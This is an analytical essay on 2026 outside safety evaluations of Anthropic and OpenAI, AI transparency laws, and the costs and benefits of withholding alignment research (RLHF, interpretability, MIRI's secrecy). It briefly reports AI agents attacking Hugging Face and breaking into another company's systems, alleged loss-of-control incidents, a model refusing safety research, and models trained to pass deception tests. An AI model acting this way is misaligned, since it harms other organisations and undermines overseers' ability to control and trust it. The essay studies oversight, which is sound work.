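According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, Apollo may speak only to employees whom OpenAI has authorized, though it can suggest names. It can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. For example, if an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was switched off for a week, Apollo can report this if it finds the gap in the system's logs. If it can't, and OpenAI declines to confirm the gap, Apollo can say only that OpenAI refused a confirmation and explain how this limits its conclusions. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

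Critics considered this much less than Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no evaluator could read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two of the four groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. She thought such conversations helped evaluators find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation had no standards yet, that it expected to deepen the relationships over time, and that evaluators could ask to speak to more employees.

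Employees may also hesitate to talk. In October, OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. One of the two said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

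By the start of December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both had outside evaluators under contract, but the main results were still to come. METR intends to publish its risk assessments of Anthropic, and Apollo plans two public reports on OpenAI. Apollo's four-month engagement will not end before March 2027.

### What laws and the White House accord require

In September, Anthropic and OpenAI also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which AI companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI presented its new assessments as support for this pledge. The accord is voluntary, and a company could work with an auditor without publishing the auditor's findings.

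California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and disclose how far outside evaluators were involved. They can redact these documents to protect trade secrets or security, but must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the full text for five years. Developers send reports of serious incidents, and summaries of the risks from models they use only internally, to a state office. These documents are exempt from public records requests. From 2027, the office must publish an annual summary of the incidents that does not identify the companies.

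New York's RAISE Act will also require large developers to publish their safety frameworks and to report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours. It takes effect in January 2027, so it had not produced any disclosures as of December 2026. Illinois will require annual audits from 2028. How much the public learns from them will depend on how much of each auditor's report is published.

The European Commission can request documents and other information from developers of general-purpose models, and can fine those that refuse or give misleading answers. Officials must protect any trade secrets they receive. The Commission can therefore learn a great deal without adding to the public record, unless it publishes a decision.

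Lawsuits can also reveal information. California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general said that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. This figure is an allegation, but OpenAI may have to answer it in court, where it cannot choose the questions as it can when negotiating with a reviewer.

### Partial inspection

The reviews of 2026 depended heavily on the companies' goodwill. Anthropic and OpenAI chose their reviewers, supplied most of the evidence and could decline to invite them again. This gives reviewers a reason to stay on good terms with the companies even when they are unpaid, as METR and Redwood acknowledged. Because the scope is narrow, a reviewer can also answer every agreed question honestly and still leave out what readers most want to know, such as why OpenAI's staff let the hacking tests continue.

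Confidentiality agreements also make it harder for outsiders to correct a reviewer's mistakes. When METR withdrew its objection about refusals, nobody else could judge whether Anthropic's explanation was good enough. A second reviewer with the same access might have disagreed, but few organizations have the skills for this work, and METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI.

Defenders of these arrangements reply that partial inspection is better than none. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) argued in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI had fallen short of Altman's pledge, but that people should still be glad of the program because nobody had forced the company to admit credible evaluators. METR and Redwood called their investigation an excellent precedent. The results partly support this view. Without METR, readers of the Opus 4.6 report would have had only Anthropic's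 word that the five redactions were harmless. Readers also learned more from the joint report about why the agents attacked Hugging Face.

The reply works only if readers know how limited the inspection was. Someone who mistakes a review of seven questions for a full audit may trust a company more than the evidence justifies. Some donors made a similar mistake when they overestimated how closely a large funder had examined its grantees. For this reason, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats Apollo's right to explain the conditions and limits of its work as an essential part of its agreement with OpenAI.

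Even a thorough review would not replace publication for other researchers. METR can tell them that Anthropic had a satisfactory explanation for the fall in refusals, but a developer whose own model refuses to help with safety research needs the explanation itself. Reviewers could identify withheld findings that would help other safety researchers and ask the company to publish them separately. METR's four tests for redactions are a similar check, but they measure what the public would learn about one model's risks, not what another laboratory could do with the information.

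## Whether withholding prevented harm

Reviewers with confidential access can establish what a laboratory withheld and whether it described the material fairly. Judging whether secrecy prevented harm, however, requires comparing what happened with what would have happened if the laboratory had published the material, which no one can observe.

### What secrecy has to achieve

Keeping a result secret does more good than harm only if four things are true:

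- Capabilities researchers would have used the result to build more powerful systems.
- Nobody else would soon have found and published it.
- It did not leak.
- The harm avoided was greater than the help that safety researchers lost.

A simple model, invented here for illustration and not taken from the literature, combines these conditions. Withholding a result is better than publishing it if

T(qc − b) + f − k > 0

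where

- T is the number of years until someone else finds and publishes the result
- q is the chance that capabilities researchers would use it if they could read it
- c is the harm per year if they did
- b is the benefit to safety per year of having it in public
- f is what researchers gain in focus by working privately
- k is the cost of secrecy, including lost criticism and lost recruits.

The last four quantities share an arbitrary unit. T is the time until a leak or independent rediscovery, whichever comes first. Either one ends the benefit of secrecy, so leaks need no separate term.

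Suppose T is 2, c is 10, b is 0.5, f is 0.3 and k is 0.6. If q, the chance of capabilities use, is 0.1, the total is +0.7 and the organization should withhold the result. If q is 0.02, the total is −0.9 and it should publish. Two colleagues who agree on every other value could therefore reach opposite conclusions by choosing different values of q, and nobody can measure q precisely enough to distinguish 0.1 from 0.02.

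T changes the size of the first term but not its sign. With these numbers, each year of secrecy does net good if q is above 0.05 and net harm if it is below. T can still change the sign of the total when the yearly gain is small. At a q of 0.06, secrecy gains only 0.1 a year, so it takes more than three years to make up for the 0.3 by which its other drawbacks exceed the gain in focus. Some people advise withholding anything that helps capabilities more than alignment. They would keep this result secret even if rediscovery were two years away, which would make the total −0.1.

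Using one T for everyone is a simplification. Capabilities researchers far outnumber alignment researchers, so they might rediscover a result in one year while alignment researchers went without it for four. In the example with q at 0.1, secrecy would then avoid a harm of 1 but lose a benefit of 2, and the total would fall from +0.7 to −1.3. For an obscure theoretical idea, alignment researchers could be the first to rediscover it, since they might be the only ones looking for it.

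The model also leaves out the option of sharing with a trusted group. Suppose such a group could provide 80% of the safety benefit, with a 20% chance that the result leaked immediately. If f and k stayed the same, the totals for the two cases would be +1.14 and −0.14, both better than complete secrecy. In the second case, publishing would still be slightly better than sharing.

### How soon others find the same thing

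GPT-2 is a rare case in which outsiders can put a limit on T. Several groups replicated the model within six months of OpenAI's announcement. Two master's students at Brown University published their own version to show that a malicious person could easily do the same. One of them, Aaron Gokaslan, told Shevlane and Dafoe in an interview that OpenAI's delay of several months was too long, since researchers who find a software flaw often wait only about a month before publishing it.

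But OpenAI had published the ideas behind GPT-2, so the replicators knew what to build and that it would work. An organization that withholds the idea itself doesn't give rivals this help, so rediscovery probably takes longer, though nobody can say how much longer.

Chain-of-thought prompting suggests that even simple ideas can take a while to appear in print. The user asks a language model to write out its reasoning before it answers, which often improves the answer, sometimes substantially, and requires no new training. Yet the paper that described it came out 19 months after the GPT-3 paper, according to *Chain-of-thought reasoning*, a page of online notes. Throughout that time, a released model was much more capable than most people realized. Researchers who assume that somebody else will publish their idea within weeks may be wrong. However, people may have discovered the trick well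 before the paper came out and used it without writing it up.

Some people credit EleutherAI with discovering chain-of-thought prompting early and keeping quiet about it. If they are right, others later found a capabilities idea that the group had withheld. Leahy wrote in 2022 that the group had done "an astoundingly good job" of not pushing every discovery it came across. This supports the general claim that EleutherAI showed restraint, but he named no discoveries, so it doesn't support the claim about chain-of-thought prompting. A dated message from the time could confirm that claim.

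Even if EleutherAI did discover chain-of-thought prompting early and keep it secret, it delayed the technique by 19 months at most, and the delay may itself have done harm. Developers can monitor a model's written reasoning, as OpenAI later did with o1. Keeping the technique secret to slow capabilities would also have postponed research on whether such reasoning can be trusted.

Shevlane and Dafoe object to this way of counting. They argue that a researcher should ask "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" rather than discount the harm of publishing because another group will soon publish the same thing. If ten groups were going to find the same idea a month apart, each could truthfully say that its own silence would delay the idea by only a month, so the first would publish. But if all ten kept quiet, the delay might be a year or more.

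This is a good argument for a shared norm, but a group deciding alone can't assume that the other nine will follow it. The group bears all the disadvantages of secrecy and may gain only the month. Conjecture hoped that other organizations would adopt rules like its own, but after four months it knew of only one that had, and that one had done so privately. An organization deciding alone should use the short T for its own decisions and the long T when arguing for a common policy.

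### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The most serious suspected case of alignment research speeding up capabilities involves reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare a model's answers and choose the better ones. Developers train a second network to predict these choices, then train the model to give answers that this network scores highly. The method lets them train a model towards goals that are easy to recognize but hard to define, such as being helpful. Paul Christiano worked on it at OpenAI from 2017 as a first step towards more ambitious alignment methods, and OpenAI later used it in ChatGPT.

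Christiano (2023) defended this work in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, arguing that simpler methods, such as training a model to imitate good answers, worked nearly as well commercially, and that other developers would have adopted RLHF once it mattered to them. Several alignment proposals depend on the same components as RLHF, including debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a person judge a difficult question. Christiano also thought researchers could learn more about the failures of RLHF by building it than by speculating.

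In a footnote he added after readers responded to the post, he guessed that his research on RLHF and early language models had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent while he was doing it, and had perhaps brought powerful AI closer by a few days.

One commenter thought RLHF had mattered far more commercially than Christiano's post suggested. He estimated that ChatGPT alone had led to about $10 billion in additional AI investment and attributed most of this to RLHF. Christiano replied that other differences from earlier models mattered much more. He said OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to converse directly with users and made it easier for more people to try, and the public had not noticed how much language models had improved since GPT-3. He thought people would have noticed eventually, probably when GPT-4 came out.

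Christiano and the commenter disagreed less than it first appeared. The commenter was counting total AI investment of $200 billion to $500 billion a year, so his $10 billion was an increase of 2% to 5%, which Christiano did not dispute. Christiano guessed that the release of ChatGPT had brought AGI forward by one to four weeks, while the commenter guessed eight to sixteen. These are the most explicit public estimates of such a spillover, but both were based on intuition about how investment speeds up progress.

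They also disagreed about whether RLHF was necessary. When Microsoft released a Bing chatbot that behaved aggressively towards users, the commenter cited a guess that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and took its behaviour as evidence that simpler methods could not produce a viable product. Another participant answered that Microsoft had trained it badly even by the standards of those methods. Microsoft had not given them details of the training, so neither could prove their point.

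In the model, q was close to 1, because companies certainly used RLHF to make better products. The dispute is about c, T and b. The commenter pointed out that before ChatGPT, Anthropic was the only other capabilities-focused laboratory that had built its own RLHF system, and it employed many of the same people. This suggests T was longer than Christiano believed. But academics have since catalogued the flaws of RLHF, which they could hardly have done if OpenAI had kept the method secret.

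Yet OpenAI, which made ChatGPT, already had RLHF, so withholding the papers would mainly have slowed its rivals. Someone who believes RLHF did great harm should conclude that OpenAI's alignment researchers should not have developed it there, or that the company should not have released ChatGPT. Stephen Casper and Neel Nanda have both made a similar point about interpretability, suggesting that if a project is too dangerous to publish, its researchers should often have chosen a different one.

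Christiano also argued that delay can cause harm later. If developers avoid a technique that makes AI systems more useful, people underestimate what those systems can do, and progress is more abrupt when someone applies the technique. Some of the harm that secrecy prevents before rediscovery would then occur afterwards, so the model would overstate the benefit of secrecy. How much this matters depends on how close AI is to being dangerous when the jump comes, so a jump in 2019 would have mattered less than the same jump a decade later.

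### Interpretability

The evidence that interpretability has sped up capabilities is weaker. Critics of interpretability research noticed that the H3 architecture borrowed from work on induction heads. Doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the computing needed to relate its words to one another in the standard architecture, but slightly more than doubles it in H3. Hyena, a second design, built on H3 and cited the same research. Lawrence Chan replied that, as far as he knew, no advance inspired by interpretability had yet contributed to the best models, and that most attempts to build extra structure into networks stop helping as the networks grow.

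Chan and Marius Hobbhahn distinguished three ways in which interpretability could help capabilities. A discovery might directly improve a network, inspire someone to design a better one, or give engineers a tool for checking their changes faster. Only the second had clearly happened. They thought basic insights into how networks work were riskier to publish than methods for detecting something in a particular network, and that further examples of a known finding were the safest.

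A serious objection to judging a publication policy by its average result is that a few results probably account for most of the benefit and most of the harm. A researcher who has published five minor findings without incident has learned little about whether publishing a major one would be safe. The objection applies equally to secrecy, since a policy that hides a hundred harmless findings may also hide the one that alignment most needed.

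One participant in the discussion of H3 found a gap in the common argument that findings mostly help capabilities because more people work on capabilities. If there are already many ways to make a model more powerful, one more may add almost nothing. If there is no known way to align it, the first workable approach could be very valuable. The number of people who might use a finding therefore doesn't determine whether it helps capabilities or alignment more.

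Another writer argued that people underestimate the drawbacks of secrecy because they imagine interpretability as one great insight that a small group could find alone. It may develop more like ordinary software, which improves because thousands of users complain about it, correct it and add to it. That writer would accept powerful AI arriving six months sooner if it meant that everyone who trained a model could easily look inside it. Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on whether people would use the tools to make models safer. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* recommends looking for methods with a clear path from analysis to improvement, and many engineers will take improvement to mean a better score.

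Hobbhahn and Chan also described a harm unrelated to capabilities. If researchers publish a test for deception, developers may train their models until they pass it, and the test may then miss other kinds of deception. Keeping some tests private avoids this. The reason for secrecy is unusually clear here because a test's value depends on developers not training against it, and independent evaluators can still use a private test.

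### Races and misuse

Before MIRI adopted its policy, Bostrom considered whether open research would make AI safer in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). His main worry was that openness could tighten the race to develop AI. Suppose the leading developer is two years ahead and knows a safety method that would delay its system by six months. It can use the method and still finish first. If open publication has cut its lead to three months, it may have to choose between using the method and winning.

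Bostrom's worry applied to source code, scientific findings and possibly information about capabilities. He thought openness about safety measures and an organization's goals was probably good, whether one cared mainly about people alive today or about all future generations. He favoured letting outsiders contribute to a project's safety work and supervise its plans.

MIRI's work doesn't fit neatly into Bostrom's categories. A transparent alternative to gradient descent would be both a safety measure and a major scientific finding about how to build AI. RLHF is also a safety method that improves products. Bostrom's distinction helps with a list of a system's known faults, which a developer could publish at little risk, but it gives less guidance about research whose safety benefit comes from a new way of building the system.

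He also thought faster AI progress would probably be good in the short and medium term. It might, for example, reduce the roughly 1.2 million annual road deaths. If so, someone who cares only about that period should give c a negative value and has no reason to favor secrecy. The argument for nondisclosure assumes that much more dangerous systems will follow and that the world will be better prepared if they come later.

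Secrecy also carries a political risk. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, observed that many people were justifiably afraid of leaving the power to create AGI and choose its values to a few. Withholding a finding reduces the number of people who could build AGI, but increases the advantage of those who have the finding. This was a small concern at MIRI, which was not building AGI, but it is a larger one at a frontier laboratory.

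Shevlane and Dafoe examined a different danger, deliberate misuse. They asked whether publishing a finding would help attackers or defenders more, and thought AI researchers had borrowed too readily from software security. When someone reports a software flaw, the maker can often write a fix within weeks and send it to users automatically. Other flaws are harder to fix. In 2003, a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the locks. Shevlane and Dafoe concluded that openness probably does less for security in AI than in software.

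They expected publication to give the most help to attackers skilled enough to apply a finding but not to discover it. A large developer may not need the paper, and an amateur may be unable to use it. The same reasoning applies to the more recent warnings about dual use in *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) and *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026). Withholding a control technique does little to stop a government or company that could develop its own, but it does more to stop someone who has downloaded an open model and lacks only the technique.

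Their framework, which they said they designed for intentional misuse, fits accidental harm less well. In alignment, the company whose system might cause a disaster is also the one that has to prevent it, so attackers and defenders are not separate groups. Only a few companies would need to adopt a correction to the most powerful systems, so telling them privately is practical. Private disclosure would reach the people who can act on the finding, but also those best able to use it to advance capabilities.

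### Time that more researchers cannot replace

Alignment researchers often defend risky work by saying that it helps alignment more than capabilities. Soares rejected this argument in 2022. He drew on the idea of differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies while speeding up those that protect against them, but thought many people applied it badly.

As an illustration, he supposed that alignment needs 1,000 person-years of research. Many people can divide 900 of those years among themselves in five-year pieces. The other 100 consist of four problems that each need 25 years of continuous work, because each step depends on the one before. If AGI is 26 years away, there is just enough time. A paper that completes all 900 years of shareable work but brings AGI two years closer would be a disaster, since the four long problems would remain unfinished.

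This explains why he could favour secrecy even for research that helps alignment a great deal. However, the numbers are invented, and the conclusion depends on the deadline being close to the time required. If AGI is nine years away, as the median MIRI researcher estimated in 2023, and the long problems need 25 years, a two-year delay does not save anyone. If AGI is 60 years away, losing two years does little damage.

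Publication can also shorten the work on problems that have to be solved in sequence. A researcher who reads an unfinished theory may start at the third step instead of the first, or notice that the second was a mistake. When an organization hides such work, everyone outside has to repeat the steps in order. The belief that time is scarce because of these problems is therefore also a reason to publish conceptual research of the kind MIRI did. Soares expected the important advances to come from small groups, in which case withholding the research causes less delay if the right people are already in the group.

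He was more hopeful about theoretical work like MIRI's than about most alignment research, provided the researchers did not publish large advances that would bring AGI closer. He thought unusual research was less likely than mainstream research to speed up AI, but might speed it up by more, because nobody else was about to have the same idea. In the model, such research has a low q, a high c and a long T. The long T raises the stakes of deciding whether to publish, and that decision still depends on guesses about q and c.

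One reader replied that this kind of reasoning can support almost any conclusion, because most of the ways research might help alignment have not happened yet. Researchers will tend to conclude that their own work is beneficial. Secretive groups face the same temptation, since it is flattering to believe that one's ideas are too powerful to share.

### MIRI's hidden research

A condition in Soares's 2018 announcement makes part of MIRI's reasoning testable. He wrote that if deep learning was already on the brink of AGI, MIRI's ideas were less likely to influence capabilities and would be valuable mostly for their direct application to deep learning. Many of his colleagues thought short timelines were at least plausible. But MIRI's staff disagreed, and he was not comfortable with a policy that would be safe only if AGI was near.

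Three months later, OpenAI announced GPT-2. By July 2026, AI agents that developers had trained by gradient descent could set up their own message board and break into another company's systems. Such agents may not be close to AGI, but it is hard to dispute that deep learning advanced a long way without a new theory of optimization. This is more like the world in which Soares considered the hazard less important, so q for MIRI's new projects was probably lower than its staff had to allow for in 2018.

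The same progress reduces b. A transparent alternative to gradient descent would have done little for safety if companies kept using gradient descent, unless some of its ideas carried over. With both q and b near zero, the first term of the model is also near zero, and the result depends on whether the gain in focus outweighed the harm from secrecy. The evidence for the gain is reports from researchers who felt freer working in private. The harm includes the loss of criticism that might have exposed a flaw in the theory years earlier.

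Biosecurity provides some evidence that secrecy can hinder a research community. Members of the effective altruism movement have long been careful about what they discuss in that field. One of them reported that newcomers deferred to senior people without understanding their reasons and kept returning to a short list of approved ideas. A professor sympathetic to the movement's aims could not see how it expected to solve a problem it was unable to discuss. These are anecdotes, and biosecurity researchers have clearer dangers to hide than MIRI did, but they suggest that secrecy can do a lot of harm even when nothing leaks.

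None of this proves that MIRI's decision was unreasonable when it was made. Suppose that in 2018 its staff thought short and long timelines were equally likely, with a q of 0.02 if they were short and 0.18 if they were long. The average q is 0.1, which gives secrecy an expected value of +0.7 using the other numbers from the earlier example. If timelines then turned out to be short, the result would be −0.9, even though the decision had been sensible.

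MIRI published no such estimates, so outsiders can judge only the general argument for withholding. That argument was stronger against posting the work publicly than against showing it to trusted alignment researchers. A choice that was reasonable in 2018 also needed reconsidering as evidence about deep learning accumulated.

The projects' failure by 2020 doesn't settle whether withholding the research prevented harm or whether secrecy held the research back. The chance that a research program helps capabilities depends on how likely it is to produce something usable and how likely people are to use it. The failure suggests that the research was less likely to produce something usable than MIRI had hoped, but MIRI could not have known this in advance. The failure also doesn't show that the notes were harmless, since a method can be too limited to align a powerful system and still contain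 a trick that makes training cheaper. Nor does it prove that secrecy was the cause, since a public version of the program might have failed too.

To check whether the old notes contained anything dangerous, MIRI could still show them to a few experienced machine-learning engineers under a confidentiality agreement and ask whether they would have found a use for the notes in 2018. The engineers would have to allow for hindsight, and they might miss an application that takes decades to appear. But if they found nothing beyond what later research had already made public, MIRI would have little reason left to keep the notes secret.
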